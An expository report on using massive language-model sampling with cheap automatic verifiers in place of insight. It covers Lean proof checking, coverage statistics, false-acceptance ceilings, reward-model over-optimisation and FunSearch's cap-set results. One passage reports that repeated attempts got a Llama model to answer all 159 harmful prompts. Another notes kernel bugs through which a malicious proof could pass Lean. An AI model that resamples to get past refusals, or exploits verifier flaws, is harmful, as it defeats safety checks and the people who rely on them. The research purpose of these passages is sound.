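# Massive sampling against cheap verifiers as a substitute for insight

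## Generating candidates and checking them: background and terms

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. One can try to solve them with little understanding by generating a very large number of possible answers, testing each one automatically and keeping those that pass. Since 2023 researchers have applied this method with language models, programs that produce text after training on large amounts of it, and have obtained new mathematical constructions, better algorithms and proofs of open problems. If a person had found some of these by hand, colleagues would have credited insight. How far the method can replace insight is a question for mathematics and psychology. It also matters for iterated amplification, a proposal in AI safety for building a capable and trustworthy reasoner out of many small steps of weaker reasoning.

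A simple way to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers is to try dividing it by each prime in order. The first twenty-two primes fail, but the twenty-third, 83, goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The gap between solving and checking widens fast as the numbers grow. If a 200-digit number is the product of two 100-digit primes, this method could mean trying about 10⁹⁷ primes, while checking the answer by long multiplication takes about 10,000 single-digit products, which a computer finishes in an instant.

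A *candidate* is one proposed answer. In the 8,051 example it is a pair of numbers, but it can also be a program, a proof, a construction or a piece of text. The *proposer* generates candidates. A list of primes was enough for 8,051; in modern work the proposer is usually a language model. The *verifier* is an automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate, and a *cheap* verifier needs so little computation per candidate that one can run it on thousands or millions of them. Multiplication gives only a yes or a no, so it can't distinguish a near miss from a wild guess. Other verifiers return a graded score. For example, a program that checks a packing of circles in a square can confirm that no two overlap and then add up the radii, and the total shows which of two valid packings is better.

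A quicker way to factor 8,051 is to notice that it is 49 less than 8,100. Both 49 and 8,100 are squares, so 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). This trick, which goes back to Fermat, is also a search. It takes the squares above the number in order, subtracts the number from each, and stops when the remainder is a square. For 8,051 the first try succeeds. For 8,049, which is 3 × 2,683, the same procedure takes 1,254 tries, while dividing by primes takes two. The apparent cleverness was a search order that suited 8,051. In this report, *insight* means the step that makes a proposer likely to produce a good candidate at all, whether or not that step is itself a search.

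### Lean, a verifier for proofs

Multiplication can check a factorisation, but proofs need a more elaborate verifier, and much of the recent work uses Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving computer code correct. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes it as both a programming language and a proof assistant, with a small trusted kernel. A user gives Lean a statement and a proof, both written in its formal language. Lean translates the proof into elementary logical steps, and the kernel checks that each follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems, and rejects the whole proof if any step does not. An author can leave a gap by writing the placeholder "sorry", but Lean treats the gap as an extra axiom, and a single command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

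If a proof passes the kernel's check, nobody has to trust its author. Course notes from MIT (2026) compare such a proof to a certificate in cryptography, a short object that one party produces and another can check efficiently. A person, a small proof-writing routine or an AI system can search for the proof by any method, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

Checking a proof in Lean still requires some trust. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones that may exploit bugs, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For malicious attempts it recommends a stricter tool, the comparator. Someone writes the statement in a trusted file, and the comparator confirms that the submitted proof addresses exactly that statement. It can also run the proof through several independently written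 kernels. Even with the comparator running, a malicious program could get a proof of any statement accepted, including a false one, through a kernel bug that the developers fixed in July 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports another bug, found and fixed during work to prove parts of the kernel correct. Either bug could have caused a *false acceptance*, in which the verifier passes a wrong candidate. Such bugs are rare and can be fixed. A more common danger is *misformalisation*, in which the formal statement does not match the meaning of the original question. Lean cannot detect this and will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

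### The British Museum algorithm

Programs that search for proofs are nearly as old as AI research. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described the Logic Theorist, which looked for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. The obvious alternative was to list every possible proof, shortest first, until one ended in the desired theorem. They called this the British Museum algorithm because it seemed to them about as sensible as setting monkeys at typewriters to reproduce the museum's books (quoted in Wikipedia, *British Museum algorithm*).

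They objected that exhaustive search would, by their estimate, take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes. Suppose that each step of a proof allows 20 legal moves. There are then 8,000 possible three-step proofs and about 10¹³ ten-step proofs. Their computer, the JOHNNIAC, performed some 15,000 operations a second. Even at one operation per proof, which is far too few, the ten-step proofs alone would have taken it over twenty years. Their objection to blind enumeration still holds on faster hardware, because with 20 moves per step, a machine a billion times faster can search proofs only about seven steps longer in the same time.

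The Logic Theorist avoided an explosion of candidates by restricting which ones it tried. To derive "r implies (r or r)" from the axiom "p implies (q or p)", it worked backward from the goal. The first variable of the goal is r, so r must replace p, and the program didn't need to test any other substitution for p. It also attempted substitutions only in theorems that resembled the goal, about a tenth of its list. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* when it was given them in their printed order and allowed to reuse each one it had proved.

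The Logic Theorist's success depended heavily on which earlier theorems its makers chose to give it. With all of them in memory, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With only the axioms, it failed. With the axioms and one well-chosen earlier theorem, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. Extra theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes with every prior theorem available, but 15 minutes with the axioms and a single theorem, because the longer list led to so many dead ends.

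### Two views of insight

Psychologists have not agreed on what insight is or how it works, as Schooler, Fallshore and Fiore note in *Putting Insight into Perspective*. Two positions matter here because they give the phrase "a substitute for insight" different meanings.

The older one comes from the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife between 1913 and 1920. A chimpanzee faced with a banana out of reach would often pause, then fetch a stick or stack boxes without interruption. Köhler thought that during the pause the animal came to see the scene differently, with the stick now a tool for raking. Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, retells this work along with a geometrical puzzle of the kind Köhler used. A rectangle has one corner at the centre of a circle and the opposite corner on the circumference, and the task is to find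 the length of the diagonal joining the other two corners. Drawing the second diagonal, from the centre to the circumference, makes the answer plain, because that line is a radius and the diagonals of a rectangle are equal. Köhler then asked why anyone should think of drawing that line before knowing what it would show. He had no real answer and only remarked on how well directed the brain's operations seem to be. But if insight is a restructuring of this kind, trying more candidates within the old way of seeing the problem will not reproduce it.

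The American psychologist Donald Campbell took the opposite position in a 1960 article on "blind variation and selective retention". He held that every real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them and a means of keeping the winners. In his account, thinking is also trial and error. The thinker tries out actions on a mental picture of the world and carries out only the one that passes, which looks like foresight from outside. The mathematician Henri Poincaré had earlier described something similar in his own work, where ideas combined blindly below awareness and only the harmonious combinations reached consciousness. In the terms above, his sense of beauty served as a cheap verifier.

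In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), Simonton, who has defended the theory for decades, admits to having wrongly equated "blind" with "random", which Campbell never did. Simonton now defines blindness using three numbers between 0 and 1: *p*, the initial probability that the thinker produces an idea; *u*, the idea's actual usefulness; and *v*, how much the thinker knew of that usefulness beforehand. An idea is "sighted" to the degree *puv* and creative to the degree (1 − *p*)*u*(1 − *v*), so an idea with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5 has a creativity score of about 0.41. If an expert immediately produces an answer already known to work, *p*, *u* and *v* all equal 1, so the answer is fully sighted and, by this measure, not creative at all.

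Critics object that good thinkers guess well rather than blindly. Campbell agreed that most hypotheses are wise, but held that this wisdom comes from earlier rounds of trial and selection and cannot by itself explain the next advance. His reply is consistent but hard to test, because almost any lucky or learned guess can be redescribed this way. Cziko reports that Campbell conceded the theory was difficult to test in studies of thinking. Gabora (2013) argues that when Picasso made a series of sketches for a painting, each sketch changed the standard by which he judged the next, so the sketches never competed under the common test that the theory requires. This objection is serious for Picasso's sketches but has much less force for factoring or proof, where the test stays the same however many candidates fail it.

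Newell and colleagues thought the quarrel, as psychologists usually phrased it, rested on confusion. Every problem solver tries possibilities in some order. On their account, approaching a problem "meaningfully" means having a strategy that either shrinks the set of possibilities or puts a solution early in the sequence. The working definition of insight given earlier closely follows theirs, and Fermat's method applied to 8,051 is a fair example.

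If Köhler was right, search can substitute for insight by reaching the same result without understanding, but it stops working when there are too many candidates to try. On Campbell's view, the machine does what the mind was already doing, with different equipment. A successful search is then weak evidence about whether insight was needed. We need to know how likely the proposer was to succeed on each try, since a one-in-a-thousand chance becomes a near certainty over enough tries, and whether those odds came from people, from training or from earlier rounds of the search itself.

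### Amplification and the problem of the flash

Some tasks have no cheap verifier. When designing a transit system, for example, no program can score a plan and no single person can judge it well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training scheme for such tasks that alternates two operations. In *amplification*, a person splits a question into subquestions, passes each to a copy of an AI model and composes an answer from the replies. The person and the copies together are more capable than a single copy. *Distillation* then trains the model to give the answers from this slower process directly. The person then works with copies of the improved model, and the cycle repeats.

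Christiano calls the ideal behind this process HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". It is an imaginary tree of people, each of whom answers a question by consulting copies of themselves on subquestions. If everyone asks ten subquestions and the tree goes six levels down, the bottom level has a million copies. The hope is that the trained model will come to approximate this tree.

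This can reach hard questions only if something like *factored cognition* is true, the hypothesis that people can split hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces. Some tasks split easily. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the model had to apply a reshuffling of up to 64 items many times over, and applying it 32 times is the same as applying it 16 times and then 16 times more. They acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems, because a hand-written program did the splitting. They also grant that solving the pieces independently can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Their scheme doesn't require a clean division, since the subanswers need only help a little and the trained model can find its own holistic shortcuts. But the subanswers have to help in every round, because the model has nothing better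 to imitate if the person can't think of any set of subquestions that improves on its own answer.

A flash of insight looks like such a case. Any assistant can easily answer "Is 8,051 a little less than a square?" or "What if we drew the other diagonal?", but thinking to ask either question is hard, and whoever asks it has already had the idea. Trial division, by contrast, splits perfectly into separate questions, because "Does 83 divide 8,051?" can be answered without answering any other. Search may therefore let amplification do without the flash of insight, if enough small, separate tries can reach the same result and something can recognise the right one.

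## Best-of-n sampling with automatic checks

*Best-of-n sampling* is the simplest way to use many tries. It draws *n* candidates independently from the same proposer, runs the verifier on each, and keeps one that the verifier accepts or the one that it scores highest. With a language model, this means asking the same question *n* times. The answers differ because the model picks each piece of text partly at random. The number of tries needed depends mainly on *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds.

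If the tries are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.001, this is about 63% after 1,000 tries and 95% after about 3,000. The average number of tries up to and including the first success, *E*, is 1/*p*, or 1,000 in this example. This follows from *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, because there is always a first try, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the search starts over.

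Making the proposer ten times likelier to succeed therefore helps as much as making the computer ten times faster. Insight, in the sense defined earlier, is whatever raises *p*. Sampling makes up for a low *p* with more computation, but some values of *p* are too low for this to be practical. A program that wrote the ten-step proofs of the earlier example at random would need about ten trillion tries to produce a particular one. If training has given a language model a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving the same theorem, a thousand tries will usually take very little computation.

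### Measuring coverage

*Coverage*, also written pass@k, is the share of test problems for which at least one of *k* candidates is correct.

Estimating it takes some care. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 samples right on some problem, and we want its chance of success in three tries. Putting *p* = 0.2 into the formula gives 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. But the true *p* is unknown, and this shortcut comes out too low on average. The standard estimator instead counts subsets. Ten samples contain 120 different sets of three, and 56 of those contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. In general, with *N* samples of which *c* are correct, the estimate for one problem is

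pass@k = 1 − (*N* − *c* choose *k*) / (*N* choose *k*),

and coverage is the average of this over all problems. The estimate is unbiased because any *k* of the *N* samples are themselves a fair draw of *k*.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, the study that made repeated sampling a research subject of its own, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used this estimator. Their models are far weaker than those of 2026, which makes it easier to see what sampling alone contributes. They used five tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), harder word problems (MATH), formal statements to prove in Lean (MiniF2F-MATH), programming-contest problems (CodeContests) and bug reports from real software projects (SWE-bench Lite). A proof checker or a set of tests can automatically verify answers to the last three. For the word problems, they compared each final answer with the answer key, which someone with a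 new problem would not have.

"Large Language Monkeys" tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, making up to 250 attempts per problem. In each attempt, the model searched through a project and edited its code. It solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

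On the other four tasks, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem, and some very weak models improved greatly. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. The exceptions were the eight Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). None of them solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 tries. The researchers suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

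Ten thousand failures suggest that *p* is below about 0.0003, since at that rate so many failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. They don't prove that *p* is zero. Brown and colleagues point out that a model that gives every possible text some probability would solve everything if it could sample forever. In practice, sampling only finds solutions that the proposer already makes fairly likely, and it found none for Pythia in contest programming.

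Coverage can also overstate a model's ability. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. MATH counts only the final answer, which is often a small whole number, so a good part of that 57% may be lucky guessing. Brown and colleagues checked for this in a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the easier problems in GSM8K. They read 105 solutions that had reached the right answer and found the reasoning sound in more than 90%. That result is little evidence that Pythia's reasoning was sound.

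### Why coverage follows a power law

Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average MATH problem in 27% of tries. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that ten tries per problem give 61% coverage, measured on Brown and colleagues' samples. Coverage would be 96% if every problem were equally hard, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Brown and colleagues found that for most models and tasks coverage follows the curve exp(−*ak*⁻ᵇ), where *a* and *b* are positive and fitted to the data. When coverage is high, *ak*⁻ᵇ nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so each tenfold increase in samples cuts that share by about the same factor. If *b* is 0.3, for example, ten times as many samples leave half as many problems unsolved. The curve fits less closely than the corresponding laws for training do, and the fit is visibly poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on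 the Lean problems.

The power law is odd because the chance of still having failed on any single problem after *k* tries is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that one try succeeds, and this shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how *p* varies across problems. If *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ is 1/(*k* + 1), so ten tries leave about 9% of the problems unsolved and a hundred leave about 1%. If every problem had *p* = 0.5, ten tries would leave only 0.1%. After *k* tries, most of the problems still unsolved are those with *p* below roughly 1/*k*, so the curve depends on how many such problems the set contains.

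They prove this in both directions. If the density of problems near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*ᵇ⁻¹, then the negative logarithm of coverage falls as *k*⁻ᵇ. Under mild conditions the converse also holds, so a power law in the average implies a heavy tail of very hard problems. The Pythia models' results on MATH fit this account, as do results from repeated attempts to get AI systems to answer harmful requests. The most convincing evidence comes from an exception, Llama 3 8B, which answered all 159 harmful prompts within the allowed number of attempts. It had no tail of very hard cases, and its curve fell faster than any power law, as the theory predicts.

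The theory assumes a distribution of difficulty and doesn't explain why sets of problems have such tails. It also describes only averages, and a smooth curve over other problems gives little help in estimating *p* for one particular open problem. Someone trying to solve that problem therefore has little basis for predicting whether the first success will come on the next try or never.

### Without a sound check

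Coverage counts a problem as solved if any sampled answer is correct, but the correct answer still has to be found. Lean's kernel does this for proofs written in Lean. For ordinary word problems, Brown and colleagues tried three common substitutes. *Majority voting* takes the most frequent final answer. A *reward model*, trained to score answers by their apparent quality, can pick the one with the highest score. The third method is a majority vote weighted by these scores.

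On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct sample) rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of the three selection methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. With 10,000 samples, these methods missed more than half of the problems for which a right answer had been sampled. Voting can make a model more consistent, but it can't pick out a correct answer that rarely appears. If the right answer turns up in 1% of samples and some wrong answer in 20%, drawing more samples only makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

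### The ceiling set by false acceptances

Tests and judges that pass most right answers and reject most wrong ones can still be too weak. Let *s* be the chance that a right answer passes the verifier, and *f* the chance that a wrong one does. A candidate is both right and accepted with probability *ps*, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. Among accepted candidates, the share that are right is therefore

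P(correct given accepted) = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A verifier that passes every right answer and one wrong answer in a hundred has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.01. If *p* = 0.2, about 96% of the answers it accepts are right. If *p* = 0.001, about 9% are. Drawing more samples doesn't raise these percentages, because the formula doesn't include the number of samples. With *p* = 0.001, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of containing a right answer, but an accepted answer picked at random is right only about 9% of the time.

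An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by *s*/*f*. Here the odds start at 1 to 999, and a factor of 100 raises them only to about 1 to 10. An accepted answer can be trusted only if *f* is well below *p*. For 90% confidence at *p* = 0.001, *f* must be about 0.0001. Rarer discoveries need stricter checks, which is why the method works so well with proof checkers, whose *f* is close to zero.

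Rejecting right answers is a much smaller problem. If *f* is zero and the verifier rejects half of all right answers, the search needs twice as many samples to get the same result. Such rejections are common. Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems at least one such solution failed. A strict verifier does harm only when the search has few attempts. On a set of software tasks, Iyengar found that filtering a single attempt through an AI judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct work and there was no second attempt.

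Iyengar also derives how success approaches the ceiling. Let *A* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* be the chance that the verifier accepts a candidate at all. If the system submits a random accepted candidate out of *n*, it is right with probability

(*ps*/*A*) × (1 − (1 − *A*)ⁿ).

In the example with *p* = 0.001, the success rate is about 6% after 100 samples and 9% after 1,000, and it barely rises after that. False acceptances have little effect when there are few samples. If *s* = 1, they lower the success rate by at most *n* times *f* compared with a perfect check, which is five percentage points for five samples and *f* = 0.01. A flawed verifier that looks excellent in a small trial can therefore still fail in a large search.

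In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts re-marked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The share of false acceptances rose with the number of attempts the model had needed before an answer passed. The formula predicts this, because a problem that takes many attempts probably has a low *p*. AI judges given the same answers underestimated how many were wrong.

### Weak programmers and incomplete tests

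Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling on real code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming tasks with a few tests per task. Other researchers later wrote much more thorough tests for the same tasks, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the thorough ones to judge whether a program was actually correct. For each model, they took at least 200 samples per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, and counted the programs that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones.

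The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. If GPT-4o is right on its first try more often than a weak model's accepted programs are right, no amount of resampling will let the weak model catch up, and this was the case for several of the models tested. This limits the hope, encouraged by Brown and colleagues' results, that many cheap samples can replace a better model.

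They then asked when to stop sampling if the amount of computation doesn't matter but using a wrong program does harm. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models compared. The false acceptance rate rose with the number of tries, even though each try is independent of the last. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ shows why. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with *p* = 0.87, and 42% as hard, with *p* = 0.13. The tests pass every right program and a quarter of wrong ones.

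If the first program fails the tests, the chance that the task is easy drops from 58% to 17%, because failures are rare on easy tasks. A second failure lowers it to 3%. The third try has a 15% chance of producing a correct program that passes and a 21% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is better to stop after two tries.

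These results come from short coding tasks with human-written tests, and the numbers depend on how much harm a wrong program does. For some models, such as Code Llama, false acceptances rose only slowly with the number of tries, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that passes some wrong answers. It also affects training on accepted samples, because wrong answers that pass end up in the training data.

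Iyengar's later results seem to contradict this. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the stronger a model was, the more of its wrong programs passed the original tests, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because Stroebl and colleagues' main result concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's figures give the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which is *f*. Suppose a strong model is right nine times in ten and has *f* = 0.31, while a weak one is right one time in ten and has *f* = 0.015. About 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are then wrong, against 12% of the weak model's. Since a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch, *f* depends on the model as well as the verifier, and tests that were adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for its successor.

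### Over-optimising a learned judge

Many tasks have neither a proof checker nor tests, so a reward model often scores the candidates instead. Best-of-n can then submit the highest-scoring candidate rather than a random accepted one. The accuracy this can reach depends on how reliable the reward model's highest scores are. More samples push the winning score higher, into a range where the reward model had few training examples and where its errors matter most. Past some point, drawing more samples lowers accuracy. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*, although it doesn't require any intent to cheat.

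In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and used a reward model to choose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% as the search increasingly found wrong answers that the reward model scored highly.

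Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the process as a contest between two groups. The system succeeds if the best-scoring right answer beats the best-scoring wrong answer. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve with mean μ_c and spread σ_c, and those of wrong answers one with mean μ_w and spread σ_w. The highest of *n* draws from a bell curve is roughly its mean plus its spread times √(2 ln *n*). With few samples the means decide the contest, and right answers usually have the higher mean. With many samples the spreads decide it. If wrong answers have the wider spread, their best score eventually overtakes, at around

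*n*\* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

If the means differ by 1 and the spread is 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the crossover comes at about 260 samples. If the spread for wrong answers is 1.5, it comes at about seven. So a small difference in the judge can make a large search harmful instead of useful. When right answers have the wider spread, accuracy climbs toward 100%, but much more slowly than with a perfect check.

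Yano and colleagues scored Brown and colleagues' samples with six reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often varied more, so the top-scoring sample in a large set can be wrong. Similarly, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) show in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under general conditions, selecting more strongly on an imperfect score either always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single threshold and hurts beyond it.

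Two methods partly remedy over-optimisation. Yano and colleagues estimate the two bell curves from the scores alone, without knowing which answers are right, and stop sampling once they predict that more samples will do harm. This raised accuracy in the cases where over-optimisation occurred. Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce part of the reward model's internal workings on typical answers, then subtract a penalty from an answer's score when the network predicts badly. On GSM8K this kept accuracy at 81.1% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard the combined score reached 11.0% and the penalty alone reached 22.1%, so picking the most typical answer worked better on those tasks than using the reward model.

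Both remedies limit the search, which makes sense when right answers are common and the aim is to avoid unusual mistakes. They work less well for discovery, because the right answer may appear only once in ten thousand samples, and a penalty on unusual answers may well remove it along with the mistakes.

### Combining weak verifiers

Another approach is to use several judges. If their errors were independent, each acceptance would further multiply the odds that an answer is right. Two independent checks with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0.01 would turn odds of 1 to 999 into about 10 to 1, or 91% confidence. Real judges are much weaker. Iyengar's data include eight AI judges of answers to MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems. On average they accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so one acceptance multiplies the odds by only about 1.8. Reaching 90% confidence from *p* = 0.001 would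 take about fifteen such judges with independent errors, all accepting the answer.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Weaver, a system that combines the scores of 33 verifiers (reward models and AI judges). Averaging the scores works badly because some verifiers are much better than others, so Weaver weights each one by its estimated accuracy. If two verifiers err independently, how often they agree depends on how accurate each one is. Weaver can therefore estimate each verifier's accuracy from the agreement rates of many pairs and a rough idea of how many answers are right, with almost no labelled answers.

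Across four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, with 100 samples per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver's combination of weak verifiers selected a correct answer 87.7% of the time. Majority voting scored 72.2% and a perfect verifier would have scored 91.9%, so Weaver closed most of the gap between them. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of compute, but a small model trained to imitate their combined verdict kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute.

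*FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for labelled answers. The method first adjusts the score at which each verifier counts as accepting an answer, choosing cut-offs that make the verifiers' errors look as independent as possible. It then estimates the verifiers' accuracy. The paper compares the method with Weaver on several question sets, including GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions written by experts. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly with 100 samples per question, or 50 in the last row.

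| Questions and proposer | One random answer | Majority vote | Weaver | FUSE | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama 70B | 78.0 | 82.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| GPQA, Llama 70B | 42.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 81.0 |
| GPQA, Llama 8B | 28.3 | 30.5 | 47.1 | 40.5 | 95.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1 | – | 51.2 | 54.3 | 100 |

When the proposer is usually right, the combined judges perform almost as well as a perfect check. With the smaller Llama on GPQA, they leave about half of the questions unsolved even though the right answer is nearly always among the samples. Part of that gap is misleading. The smaller model has higher coverage than the larger one (95.2% against 81.0%), which makes sense if it guesses more widely among the options. Picking the right answers out of those guesses would require knowledge of the science itself.

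The last row is the most discouraging for anyone hoping to search beyond what models can already do. Lee and colleagues kept only questions for which at least one of Gemini's 50 answers was right, so a perfect check would have scored 100%. Seven judges, some among the strongest models then available, raised accuracy from 52.1% to 54.3%. A plain average of their scores did slightly worse than picking an answer at random.

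Much of the difficulty comes from errors that the judges share. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently and equally often, about 15% would have passed that many. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single call raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by under 3%, and left final accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples. Extra judge calls help only to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes.

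## FunSearch: evolving short programs for cap sets and bin packing

In best-of-n sampling, the millionth try is no more likely to succeed than the first. *Evolutionary search* scores each candidate and has the proposer generate variants of some of the best, so the chance of a good candidate can rise as the search goes on. This requires a verifier that returns a graded score.

FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", is an evolutionary search from Google DeepMind in which a language model proposes candidate programs. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to break a record in pure mathematics and to find better rules for packing items into bins. Their model was far weaker than those of 2026, and later work has surpassed some of the results.

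### The cap set problem

The cap set problem concerns strings of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, which mathematicians call vectors of dimension *n*. Three different vectors lie on a line if their digits in each position add up to a multiple of 3, which happens exactly when those digits are all equal or all different. A *cap set* is a set of vectors with no three on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one in each dimension.

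In dimension 1, the three vectors 0, 1 and 2 form a line, so the largest cap set has 2 members. In dimension 2, the vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, and no set of five does. The largest sizes in dimensions 3 and 4 are 9 and 20. Dimension 4 corresponds to the card game Set, in which each of the 81 cards has four features with three options each, and 20 is the most cards one can lay out without a valid triple. The largest sizes in dimensions 5 and 6 are 45 and 112, and nobody knows the exact values for higher dimensions.

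Checking a cap set is fast because any two vectors determine the third on their line. A program computes that third vector for every pair and looks whether it is in the set. A set of 512 vectors has 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. Finding such a set is much harder, since dimension 8 has 6,561 vectors and there are about 10⁷⁷⁹ ways to choose 512 of them.

Mathematicians care even more about how fast the largest size grows with *n*. The vectors that contain no 2 always form a cap set with 2ⁿ members, because three different vectors must differ in some position, and two digits are too few for all three to differ there. The growth rate per dimension is therefore at least 2, and Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved that it is at most 2.756. A single cap set can raise the lower bound, because joining members of two cap sets end to end gives a cap set in a higher dimension.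 The 112 vectors in dimension 6, for example, give a rate of at least 112^(1/6), or about 2.1955. Edel raised the bound to 2.2173 in 2004 and Tyrrell raised it to 2.2180 in 2023 by combining small cap sets in cleverer ways, as *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) recounts.

### How FunSearch works

The researchers first wrote a *skeleton*, a short program that builds a cap set greedily. It gives every vector a numerical priority, then goes through the vectors from highest to lowest priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a line with two already chosen. Another function counts the set's members to get the score. The search may change only the function that computes the priority.

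That function initially returns zero for every vector. The skeleton breaks ties in dictionary order, so it picks exactly the vectors without a 2, of which there are 256 in dimension 8. In principle, the skeleton can also rebuild any cap set that has no room for another vector, if the function gives the set's members priority 1 and all other vectors 0. But a function that listed hundreds of vectors would be far longer than what the model usually writes. In practice, the *search space*, meaning the candidates that the formulation lets the search reach, consists of cap sets that a short rule can describe.

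To make a prompt, the system takes two priority functions from its database. It labels the lower-scoring one "priority_v0" and the higher-scoring one "priority_v1", then adds the header of an empty function, "priority_v2". Codey, a code-writing model, fills in the body, continuing what looks like a series of improving versions. Codey writes four such functions for each prompt. An evaluator runs each one inside the skeleton, discards those that crash or take more than 30 seconds, and stores the rest with their scores. Typically 15 copies of Codey wrote functions while about 150 ordinary processors tested them.

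A search that always builds on its current best function can get stuck at one that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate populations, or islands, and each prompt draws on only one of them. Every four hours the system empties the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from a randomly chosen surviving island. Within an island, it groups functions that have the same scores on all test inputs. It favours high-scoring groups, and shorter functions within each group.

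### Cap sets: the results

In dimension 8, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 members; the previous record was 496. Only 4 of 140 runs, or about one in 35, reached that size. The paper's results took on the order of a million samples.

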